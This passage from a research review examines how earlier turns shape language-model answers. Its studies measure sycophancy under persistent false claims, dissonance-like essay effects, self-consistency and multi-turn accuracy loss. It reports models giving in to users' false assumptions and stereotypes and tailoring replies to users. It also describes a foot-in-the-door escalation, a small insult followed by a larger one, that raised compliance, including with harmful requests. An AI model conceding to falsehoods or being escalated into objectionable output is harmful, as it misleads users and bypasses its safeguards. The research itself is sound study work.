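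No study covered here fills in all four cells, but several put the user and the model on opposite sides. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is wrong and won't give up. This user argued with a target model for up to 25 turns and changed tactics in response to each reply. In one set of 100 questions, the user assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. In another, the user took a stereotype for granted. The conversation ended when a third model judged that the target had asserted the user's mistake as its own view.

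| Model | False assumption: gave in by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: gave in by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-assumption figures include 2 to 8 questions per model for which the first reply already lacked the correct answer. In the rest, the model's own replies supported the correct answer until it gave in, so if models mainly repeated their earlier positions, they would have kept giving that answer. Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of some models. In 50% to 89% of the turns they analysed in which those models gave in, the reasoning still contained the correct position, so the user had often changed the answer without changing what the model had worked out.

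These percentages can only rise with time, because a conversation stays in the count once the model has given in. They don't show that the pressure works better as it goes on. For Claude Sonnet 5, it worked less well over time. The model was still holding out after turn 5 in 58 false-assumption conversations, and it gave in during the next five turns in 20 of them, or 34%. It was still holding out after turn 15 in 30 conversations, and it gave in during the next five turns in only 2 of them, or 7%. Perhaps the questions in those 30 conversations were the ones the model was surest about. Or each refusal may have made another more likely, which would be carry-over working against the user. An experimenter could test these explanations by sending the same late challenge after one forced refusal in some conversations and after fifteen in others.

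*FIGS* (2026) also reports that sycophancy is more common later in a conversation. In conversations with five user messages, only 6% of the failures its judge cited were in the model's first reply, while 31% were in the last. If failures were spread evenly across the five replies, 80% would come after the first. The actual share was 94%, but the excess is hard to attribute to the model's own earlier answers, because the pressure, flattery and personal disclosures in the user's messages build up over the same five turns.

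### Challenging an answer the model has already given

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model resists a false claim better if it has already given the right answer. The study used 500 medical questions, five open models and 1.2 million trials. In half the conditions, the false claim came with the question. In the other half, the model answered first and the user then objected, and the researchers kept only the conversations in which that first answer was correct.

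The models accepted the false claim in 2.53% of the first kind of trial and 6.99% of the second. The selection makes this more surprising, since the second group left out questions the model had got wrong by itself. Four of the five models followed the pattern. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, gave in less than 1% of the time in both. (An earlier comparison using the same collection of medical questions, SycEval, found the opposite, with more sycophancy when the claim came first.)

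Invented evidence also had opposite effects in the two settings. Adding several made-up sources raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08% when the claim came with the question, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when the user was challenging an earlier answer. In their written reasoning, the models examined the evidence more closely in the second setting. They also referred back to their own earlier answer more often, which was associated with giving in.

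Having answered correctly did not protect these models from the user's false claim, and may have made them more likely to accept it. But the second setting adds both an earlier answer and a user who rejects it, and being told that it is wrong may affect a model more than reading a false claim does. Researchers could help separate these effects by having the model first reply with a placeholder and the user then make the same claim.

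### Arguments and reading matter

A user who supplies an argument gives the model a reason to change its answer, so a change need not be sycophancy or carry-over. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) showed four older models 62 political statements, with arguments for or against them, and scored their answers from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). With a supporting argument in the same message as the statement, Mistral's average rose from −0.28 to 0.79. Mistral had given no earlier answer in these conversations, so commitment to one could not have caused the rise. When the argument came after Mistral had answered, its average rose less, from −0.30 to 0.46. Command R showed the opposite pattern, with its average rising from −0.38 to 0.39 in a single message and to 0.67 after an earlier answer. An earlier answer therefore did not consistently reduce the argument's effect.

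In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran longer tests. They asked a model a question with nothing before it, gave it one of four tasks that filled its context, and asked the question again. The tasks differ in how much of the context consists of the model's own commitments.

In *debate*, two models with opposing views argued about a moral dilemma or a request that might be unsafe. In *persuasion*, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind by a set method, such as citing facts or appealing to empathy. In both tasks, the history contains the model's own arguments for its side and any concessions it made. In *reading*, the model received up to 80,000 words by a political or historical figure and summarised the parts that captured their spirit. In *research*, it searched the web for such material and wrote a report.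 The histories in these last two tasks also contain text the model wrote, but the instructions never asked it to take a position.

The table gives the percentage of answers that changed sides, then the percentage of actions that did. The persuasion column covers arguments from facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
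| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok-4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

In debate and persuasion, GPT-5 moved away from the position it had started out defending, so its earlier arguments did little, if anything, to keep it there. Once it had made a concession, that concession was also in the conversation history and could have encouraged more. But the stated views mostly shifted in the early rounds, so earlier concessions can explain only a limited part of the change.

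The table doesn't show that a model's own words cause larger shifts than supplied text, because the tasks also differed in other ways. The first two tasks used moral dilemmas and safety requests, often ones on which the two models disagreed, while the other two used 51 political questions. The first two tasks also included an opponent.

The reading figures count changes in either direction, and many of these cancelled out. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4% of its answers, but its overall balance moved only 4.5 points towards the side the texts favoured, whether conservative or progressive. Some of the other changes may be ordinary variation between attempts. That variation must be small for GPT-5's stated views, since only 1.7% of them changed after research.

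To test whether specific arguments caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each question. The shifts did not consistently shrink. With conservative texts, Grok-4's answers still changed in 83% to 90% of cases on the ten topics used for this test. The general slant of the text may matter more than its arguments on the particular topic. However, the test did not include unrelated text of the same length for comparison, so it can't rule out that length caused some of the shift.

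### Whether actions moved with stated views

Geng and colleagues measured the model's actions by asking what it would do in a situation, or by giving it software tools and seeing how it used them. They then used a second model to judge which side the action supported. In one scenario, the model's task is to approve or refuse each application at a border checkpoint.

The models' actions also changed, but not by the same amount or at the same time as their stated views. In debate, GPT-5 changed its stated views more often than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 did the reverse. In persuasion, both models' stated views settled early, while their actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The totals also don't show whether a model changed its stated view and its action on the same questions.

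A model's actions are weak evidence of its opinions. In the checkpoint example, the model refuses someone whose documents are missing, and the judge counts this as support for stricter immigration controls. A model that leaned toward looser controls might well refuse too, because the rules require documents.

### Two weeks of real conversations

The best test of length so far uses real conversations. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State had 38 students replace their usual chatbot with GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student had a single continuous conversation and sent 90 queries on average. The researchers then gave five models ten unrelated requests for advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not even hint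 that the person asking was at fault.

Each model gave advice with no context and with three kinds of context: the student's real conversation, a short profile of the student based on it, and synthetic conversations of the same length. The synthetic conversations covered factual questions and writing tasks and contained nothing about the student. The last three columns show estimated increases in percentage points, and a dash means the study reports no significant increase.

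| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Unrelated text | Real conversation | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | – | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | – | – | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, unrelated text had nearly the same effect as the real conversation, so most of the increase had little to do with the user or with anything the model had agreed to. Llama's figures are less reliable because it produced gibberish with 55% of the synthetic conversations and 38% of the real ones, and the researchers excluded these cases.

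The profiles are the strongest evidence here against an explanation based on earlier answers, because they contain no replies from the model yet produced by far the largest increases in three models. But the prompt with the profile also included an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information in the profile. Testing the profile without the instruction would show whether they are right.

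Even the real conversations contain few commitments by the models being tested. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote all the replies, so the other four models were given another model's words as their own. The advice scenarios were unrelated to what the students had discussed. The study therefore tests whether a long history makes a model more agreeable in general, which it does for some models.

Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain a policy on each of ten political topics, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average, but it did when the model could work out the student's politics from it. In those cases, the match was a quarter to half a point better on a four-point scale than when the model could infer nothing. A general increase in agreeableness wouldn't produce this pattern, because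 it wouldn't depend on what the user had revealed.

### The effect of having any earlier turn

A user's message can change the model's next answer through its content or simply by being there. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, separated the two effects by comparing conversations with no earlier user message, a neutral one, and one that showed a bias such as over-optimistic planning. They measured how much the model's own decision changed when they reworded a problem to trigger a bias.

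| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

The neutral message raised Llama's bias score by 0.086, and the biased content lowered it by 0.035. Without the neutral message for comparison, the net increase would look like an effect of the user's bias. In GPT-4o the two effects cancelled out, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown no change. A neutral message raised the score in all eight models tested except Claude 3.5 Haiku.

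Bias also did not spread from the user to the model. A user message showing a given bias changed that bias in Llama-3.1-8B no more than it changed the model's other biases, and the remaining models gave the same result.

This design still doesn't fully isolate the user's influence. After the neutral or biased message, the model writes a short acknowledgement, which stays in the history while it makes its decision. Some of the effect that Weerasekara and colleagues attribute to the user's turn could come from the model's reply to it. Writing the same acknowledgement into every conversation would rule this out.

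### Whether the two pulls share a mechanism

If a user's opinion and a model's own answer acted through the same parts of the model, removing one effect might remove the other. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the parts that carry the user's opinion. They used science questions that a model answered correctly until the user named a wrong answer. They then copied internal states from the conversation without the user's opinion into the conversation that included it. Where this restored the correct answer, the overwritten state must have been carrying the user's influence.

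In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, while the model settled on an answer only from layer 17. A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Switching them off removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly on questions without an opinion. In the two other models tested, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, more heads carried the opinion.

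Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the model had already given the right answer and the user then proposed a wrong one. When the user objected without suggesting an alternative ("Are you sure?"), the overlap fell to four in ten. Several of the heads that mattered only in that case carried information about the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it.

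This suggests at least two routes, one that brings in the user's preferred answer and one that acts on the answer the model has already given. The second route is closer to carry-over, though it pushes the model away from its earlier answer. It also appeared in a comparison that changed two things at once, because the second prompt added both the model's answer and the user's objection. Comparing that prompt with one that replaces the objection with a neutral "Please answer again" would show which heads respond to the objection.

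Armstrong's study covered models from the same three families, so a direct test is possible. Researchers could switch off the attention heads that carry the user's opinion and measure whether a forced Yes still changes the next answer. If it did, the two effects would be at least partly separate. Both studies used short questions, and Chen and colleagues tested no model larger than 9 billion parameters.

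*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) raises the further possibility that both effects depend on the role the model is playing. The study tracked an internal measure of whether a model treats statements as factual. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the measure swung back and forth with the side the model was currently playing, so arguing one side in one turn did not keep the measure there in the next. Because the script assigned the sides, this is weak evidence about positions a model adopts by itself.

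*User–assistant bias* is a model's tendency to rely more on the user's turns than on its own, or the reverse, when they conflict. The most direct way to measure it is to keep the statements the same and swap who made them. Suppose the user's turn says that a meeting is on Tuesday, the model's turn says Thursday, and the user then asks for the day. In a second conversation, the experimenter swaps the two days. A model that answers Tuesday in the first and Thursday in the second is following the user. A model that answers Thursday and then Tuesday is following its own turns, and one that gives the same day both times is responding to something about the day itself. The experimenter also has to vary which turn comes first, because a model that prefers the most recent statement would otherwise appear to favour whoever spoke last.

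The same swap would work for opinions. If "Charging drivers would make cities better" raises later agreement equally in the user's turn and the model's, the effect comes from the sentence, regardless of who says it. Any extra effect in the model's turn would come from the model having said it. However, the sentence may read more naturally in one turn than the other, so the test needs wording that suits both speakers.

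## Whether the model is trying to be consistent, and when it should be

If an opinion affects the next answer more when the model has stated it than when the user has, it is tempting to explain this as we would in a person, who has taken a position and doesn't want to contradict it. The argument for this reading has three premises:

1. After agreeing with one statement, the model is more likely to agree with a related one.
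2. Neither the topic nor the user's apparent opinion accounts for the increase.
3. The increase occurs only if the earlier answer was the model's own.

The conclusion is that the model acts to stay consistent with itself.

The first premise holds only for some models and some questions. Negative coupling was common in Armstrong's study, and GPT-4o became less likely to pick a digit it had already picked. Testing the other two premises requires controls that most studies of earlier answers leave out. Even if all three held for a model, it might not be trying to be consistent, because other processes could produce the same answers.

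### Two rival explanations

The model may simply be continuing the pattern of the text. In its training text, praise tends to follow praise, and a list of Yes answers often continues with another Yes. A model that has learned these patterns will reproduce them without any goal of agreeing with itself.

Alternatively, the model may infer from its earlier answers which character or standard the conversation calls for. A chat model can write as a stern examiner or a joking friend, and its own replies are evidence of which one it should be now. If it has already failed four borderline essays, it may infer that the examiner in this conversation is strict and fail the fifth too. This resembles Bem's self-perception theory, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behavior. The idea that the model is trying to be consistent is closer to cognitive dissonance theory. *A theoretical review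 of the Proteus effect* explains that dissonance, unlike self-perception, involves stress from a contradiction between people's actions and beliefs, which they relieve by changing one or the other.

The three accounts make different predictions about what happens when the earlier answer changes in some way:

| Earlier answer | Acting to stay consistent | Continuing the text | Inferring a character or standard |
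|---|---|---|---|
| Came from someone else | Little or no effect | About the same effect | Little effect |
| Was not the model's choice | Weaker effect | About the same effect | Weaker effect |
| Concerned another topic | No effect unless the answers conflict | Some effect if the form or tone is similar | An effect if both topics reveal the same trait |

These predictions come from simple versions of each account. A model might also have learned that speakers in a text usually agree with themselves more than with each other. Continuing that pattern would give the same result in the top row as trying to be consistent, so an experiment on authorship can rule out only the cruder kinds of text continuation. The consistency and character accounts make nearly the same predictions in the first two rows and differ clearly only in the last.

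### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted a classic dissonance procedure, in which people argue for a view they don't hold and then report their own attitude. They asked GPT-4o to write an essay praising Vladimir Putin, criticising him, or about the normal distribution. They then told it that the next task was unrelated and that it should give its "true perceptions" instead of relying on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin's leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic effectiveness and his vision.

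In the first experiment's 150 conversations, ratings were about one standard deviation higher after praise than after the unrelated essay, and about one lower after criticism. Lehr and colleagues accept that text continuation could explain this, because a positive essay may make positive words more likely afterwards. But they argue that such an effect should not depend on whether the model had a choice about what to write.

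Their second experiment, with 900 conversations, therefore varied whether GPT-4o was given a choice. In half of them, the researchers told GPT-4o that it was free to choose which essay to write, but that they already had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. In the rest, they demanded a particular essay. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations above or below the average for all the conversations.

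| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Praising Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Criticising Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between praise and criticism | 1.76 | 2.32 |

About three quarters of the gap appeared even when the model had no choice. Dissonance theory predicts little change in that case, because people can attribute the essay to the order they received. Lehr and colleagues allow that text continuation may explain this part, so their case for something more human-like depends on the remaining quarter. They conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a self, meaning that it behaves in some ways as if it had one. They add that it most likely mimics human behavior and that their results are not evidence of consciousness.

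The effect of choice probably isn't due to GPT-4o writing more persuasively when it seemed to be choosing. Claude 3.5 rated the 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were, and adjusting for these ratings hardly reduced the effect. The wording of the requests is harder to rule out as a cause. The request that offered a choice also mentioned both kinds of essay and appealed for help, and either could have affected GPT-4o's later ratings of Putin. Testing several wordings of each request would help to settle this.

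The character account also predicts the effect of choice. Praise written under orders is weak evidence about the writer, just as a signature was weak evidence about the signer when Burger and Caldwell had paid for it. The second experiment is therefore evidence against a crude form of text continuation, but it doesn't favour a drive for consistency over an inference about character.

It isn't even clear that people show the effect of choice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a replication by several laboratories in which students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees changed their attitudes more than students who wrote a neutral essay. But students who had a choice about writing in favour of higher fees changed no more than those who didn't. A commentary on the replication, *From the Illusion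 of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer, Linne and Erb, 2024), found that attitudes moved towards the essay's position only among students who *reported* a high degree of freedom. However, researchers can't randomly assign that feeling, and students who had come to favour higher fees may have been more willing to say that they wrote the essay freely.

GPT-4o clearly showed an effect that is hard to reproduce in people. Its training text presumably includes many accounts of dissonance experiments, with the standard instructions and the expected result, so it may have been imitating those accounts more than the behavior of the students who took part. A version of the experiment with an unfamiliar procedure would be a better test.

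### Whether it matters who gave the answer

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) disputed the human-like reading in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They ran the first Putin experiment three more times, once through the chat website, once through the developer interface and once with the whole exchange in one message. Each time, either the model wrote the essay or the user supplied it. Ratings moved toward the essay's position in every case. They conclude that the model was responding to its context in general, and that explaining the result requires neither a self nor dissonance.

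Their result weakens the third premise, but they did not repeat the second experiment, so they have no evidence about the effect of choice. Similar shifts can also have different causes. A user who pastes in an essay praising Putin may appear to admire him, so sycophancy could cause the shift when the user supplies the essay, even if something else causes it when the model writes one. Lehr and colleagues responded in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they presented new data that they say invalidate the evidence against them.

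*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested much shorter answers and found that it mattered a great deal whether an answer was the model's own. The researchers asked models which of two figures was the latitude of a given city. They then asked again, either leaving the model's first answer visible or replacing it with "xx". The second prompt also included advice that the researchers had written but attributed to another model. This advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer.

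Kumaran and colleagues mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, which changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer. Some of the difference is due to chance. A model that picks one of two options 80% of the time will give different answers in 32% of pairs of independent attempts (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if its probabilities stay the same. But they also calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which don't depend on which answer the software selects. Seeing the first answer raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

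They ran three further experiments to find out why:

- *Another author.* They told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. It then changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so the effect disappeared.
- *A wrong answer.* They asked which of two numbers was even and always showed the wrong answer as the model's own. Gemma dropped it in 74.5% of trials, whereas it dropped its real answer in only 8.8%.
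- *Invented cities.* They put the latitudes of 400 fictitious cities in the prompt, so that the model did not have to rely on facts from its training. It changed its answer in 17.2% of trials with the first answer visible and 33.2% with it hidden, much as before.

The first of these is the best evidence for the third premise. The same answer was still in the text, so a model that simply repeated earlier answers would have repeated this one too. The wrong-answer experiment also shows that Gemma doesn't copy blindly, but a weaker tendency to copy might not show up there because Gemma can already identify even numbers.

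The two sets of results can be reconciled. An essay contains hundreds of words of argument and praise, which may affect a rating whoever wrote them, so text continuation may explain much of the shift after an essay. A bare answer such as "a" has no such content and matters only as a position that somebody took, so its effect seems to depend on who gave it.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect in Gemma to a drive for self-consistency. Their data fit this explanation, but would also fit if the model were inferring its character from its earlier answer, or had learned to expect speakers to stand by what they have said. They also asked the same question twice, whereas the foot-in-the-door pattern involves a different second question, for which it is less clear what agreeing with oneself means.

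Asking about other topics as well would separate the three accounts better. After writing in praise of Putin, a model could be asked to rate Putin, another authoritarian leader, NATO and a brand of soap. If it is acting to stay consistent, its rating of Putin should rise and the others should barely move. If it is continuing a positive tone, all four ratings should rise. If it has inferred that it is playing an admirer of strongmen, its rating of the other authoritarian leader should rise, its rating of NATO should fall, and its rating of the soap should not change.

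If a model is trying to be consistent, that should also affect how it resolves conflicts between its answers. A person who notices that two of their statements conflict can withdraw the first instead of adjusting the second. Experimenters could test for this by letting a model revise its first answer after it has given the second. If it revised the first mainly when the two conflicted and it was more confident in the second, that would be better evidence that it was trying to be consistent than any number of later answers that lean towards earlier ones.

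### A small insult and a bigger one

The closest imitation of Freedman and Fraser's procedure in a chat model involves a harmless insult. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, asked GPT-4o mini to call the user a jerk. It did so 19% of the time when this was the first request. When the user first asked it to call them a bozo, and it did, it went on to call them a jerk 100% of the time. (Elsewhere in the same write-up, Meincke and colleagues put the starting figure for this technique at 10%, which may be an average that includes their other type of request.)

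Every account of the foot-in-the-door pattern predicts this 81-percentage-point difference, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. Refusing to say "jerk" after saying "bozo" would be inconsistent, but the first exchange also gives the model a template to complete with a new word and shows that the assistant in this conversation is willing to joke. The experiment doesn't establish the second premise either, because a user who asks for one silly insult after another is probably not upset.

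An experimenter could help separate the effect of the user's first request from that of the model's reply by writing a polite refusal to say "bozo" into the model's turn. If the model still said "jerk" much more than 19% of the time, the user's first request would explain at least part of the rise. If it said "jerk" 19% of the time or less, the model's own reply would be the more likely cause.

Meincke and colleagues tentatively suggest that the behavior comes from training. Models learn from text in which people often follow through on their commitments, and human raters then reward replies that respect social norms. This is a form of text continuation that follows a social pattern, and it would produce human-like behavior without a human-like motive.

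The results for other kinds of request are mixed. Meincke and colleagues found in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026) that earlier agreement also made newer models that reason before answering more likely to comply with harmful requests. Jordan found in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) that refusing a large request made models in some families more likely to grant a smaller one, and models in other families less likely.

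### When an earlier answer should count

Carry-over is sometimes appropriate, whatever causes it. A model has good reason to follow an earlier answer in two situations. The answer may have settled something the user now relies on, such as the meaning of a word, or it may record evidence the model no longer has, such as the result of a search. But a claim isn't more likely to be true just because the model made it earlier.

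The right way to measure carry-over is to compare the model's answer in the conversation with its answer to the same question asked alone. A difference between the two may be a mistake, or it may be exactly what the user needs.

#### An agreed definition

Suppose a user and a model agree that an "active customer" is anyone who has bought something in the past 90 days, and the model counts 400 of them in January. The user then asks for the February figure. Without the earlier conversation, the model might assume a 30-day period and count 250. The two counts would then show a fall of more than a third, even if customers had behaved the same way in both months.

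In this case the earlier answer should decide the later one, because there is no correct definition of "active" for the model to discover and the two figures are useful only if they measure the same thing. The same applies to much vaguer words. If a user and a model have agreed to count any organised competition as a sport, the model should call a chess tournament a sport, even if it would have said otherwise in a new conversation.

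The agreed definition of active customers applies only to the purpose it was agreed for. If the user later needs a figure for a contract that defines the term differently, the model should use the contract's definition and point out the change. If the agreed definition turns out to give absurd results, the model should tell the user rather than silently switch to another.

#### An early factual error

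A user asks when the last train leaves, and the model says 23:40, but the right answer is 22:40. The user then asks whether there is time for a dinner that ends at 23:00. Saying yes would be consistent with the first answer but would leave the user stranded. The model should correct the departure time first and then say no.

If the model had looked up the timetable before its first answer, and the search result were no longer in the conversation history, its earlier answer would be better evidence than a fresh guess. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the visible answer was a single letter without any reasoning. It came from the same model with the same knowledge, so it gave Gemma no new evidence about the city, and the rise in confidence was an error.

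Changing an answer too readily is also an error. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's final confidence in its first answer with what Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, would give. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

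so it should be less sure but keep its answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it usually switched in this situation, and it kept its answer more often than not only if its confidence had been above about 96%. Even when the adviser was no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched more than half the time if its confidence was below 77%.

The table shows how far Gemma's confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, averaged over all trials of each kind.

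| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreed with the first answer | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagreed with the first answer | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Seeing its first answer made the model overconfident when it received no advice. When the advice opposed that answer, seeing the answer brought the average much closer to the ideal, because the model's pull toward its own answer offset its overreaction to disagreement. Weakening that pull without also fixing the overreaction could therefore make a model's answers worse whenever somebody challenges them.

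#### A chain of small steps

Suppose a user asks a model to agree, step by step, that a company may round its figures, leave out an unusual month, choose which years to compare, and so on. After ten steps, the user concludes that the company may publish a chart that misleads investors. The model would reject this conclusion if asked about it alone.

Agreeing with each step of an argument doesn't oblige the model to accept the conclusion. If each of ten independent steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). A conclusion that seems clearly wrong is also evidence that one of the steps was wrong. But the argument may be sound, and the answer the model would give if asked the question on its own may be hasty. The model should either accept the conclusion because of the argument or say which step it now doubts, and it should not accept the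 conclusion only because it agreed with the earlier steps.

One way to tell the difference is to put the whole argument in a single message and ask the model only whether it accepts the conclusion. If it accepts the conclusion there too, the argument itself may have persuaded it. If it accepts the conclusion only after agreeing step by step, something about the conversation besides the argument influenced it.

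*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with 200 moral dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against. The simulated user either gave both reasons in the first message or gave one, waited for a reply and then gave the other. The user later asked what to do, and another model scored the advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). The full study had 48,000 conversations with four models: GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

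Splitting the reasons between two messages reversed the advice in 10% to 24% of cases, depending on the model, and changing their order reversed it in 13% to 22%. The reasons were the same, so these differences are hard to defend. Tennant and colleagues compare this to getting different sums for 3 + 1 and 1 + 3. Some of the reversals may be noise, because even at their least random setting the models don't always give the same answer to the same conversation. The researchers did not run each conversation several times to measure this.

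When the two reasons came in separate messages, the later one had more influence, which doesn't suggest a strong tendency towards consistency. The model had already replied to the first reason by then, so a strong tendency to stick to its earlier reply should have favoured that reason. A weaker one may still have existed but been outweighed by a tendency to follow the latest message. This result doesn't directly test a chain of steps, because the two reasons pointed in opposite directions and the conversations were short.

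In a real chain, the user also tends to make it obvious which conclusion they want. When the simulated user stated a view at the start, the final advice from GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models moved towards it by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift.

Advice should sometimes change during a conversation. Tennant and colleagues give the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and learns on the way that their child has had a medical emergency. "Keep your promise" becomes bad advice once they hear the news. The four models generally handled such changes well, shifting their advice when the user mentioned a relevant new obstacle but not when the user talked about the weather. However, Claude Opus 4.6 hardly responded to new reasons in favour of an action in dilemmas that an AI system might face.

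#### Separate items being graded

When a model marks a pile of essays by different students, the grade it gives one essay should not affect the next, because the quality of one has no bearing on the quality of another. If earlier judgments change a grade, as they often did for the models in AMEL, a student gains or loses marks because of where their essay was in the pile.

The *standard*, however, should carry over. Suppose the marking instructions don't say how to treat a missing bibliography, and the model decides at the third essay to deduct two marks. It should then make the same deduction for every essay without one, including any it has already marked. Otherwise, identical essays can get different grades. Applying the same rule throughout treats students alike, even if the rule is too harsh.

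When a model fails several essays in a row, it can be hard to tell whether it is applying a strict standard or has become more likely to fail an essay because it failed the previous ones. Marking the same essays in several random orders can reveal the effect of earlier grades, because a fixed standard gives each essay the same grade wherever it comes in the order. If the teacher wants the essays graded on a curve, each grade should depend on the other essays, but the model should compare each essay with the whole pile, including those it hasn't read yet.

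## How earlier replies affect accuracy in long working conversations

When a model's opinion shifts during a conversation, it is often hard to say which version was better. With tasks that have right answers, such as writing a Python function that must pass a set of tests, researchers can check whether the history made the model more or less accurate. These tasks are also closer to how people use chat models at work. A user often describes what they want a little at a time, and the model's early attempts stay in the history as the user adds details.

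### One instruction, whole or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models about 600 instructions from existing tests, both whole and split across several messages. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he will need to get 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give his hourly rate, the target and the melting rate. A model that replies before the user mentions the melting will probably answer three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

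Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one piece per turn and chose whichever piece fitted the conversation best. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task and ran each instruction ten times in each format, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. As a check on the rewording, they also put all the pieces into a single message as a list. These are the scores out of 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study:

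| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Maths problems | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Across the 15 models, scores with all the pieces in one message were 95.1% as high as with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss. With one piece per turn, scores dropped by an average of 39% in relative terms, to about 61% of the original score. The first version of the paper (Laban et al., 2025) gives 39% in the text but 35% in a figure caption, while the 2026 version gives 39% in both places. Both versions also mention a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative drop of only 28%, presumably because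 the averages were calculated differently.

The scoring favoured the conversations, because a model could attempt an answer at every turn and Laban and colleagues counted its best attempt. A model given the whole instruction at once had only one attempt.

### Lower ability and lower reliability

Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts. A model's *aptitude* on an instruction is its 90th-percentile score across the ten runs, and its *unreliability* is the gap between that score and its 10th-percentile score. In the conversations, aptitude fell by about 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. On average, a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

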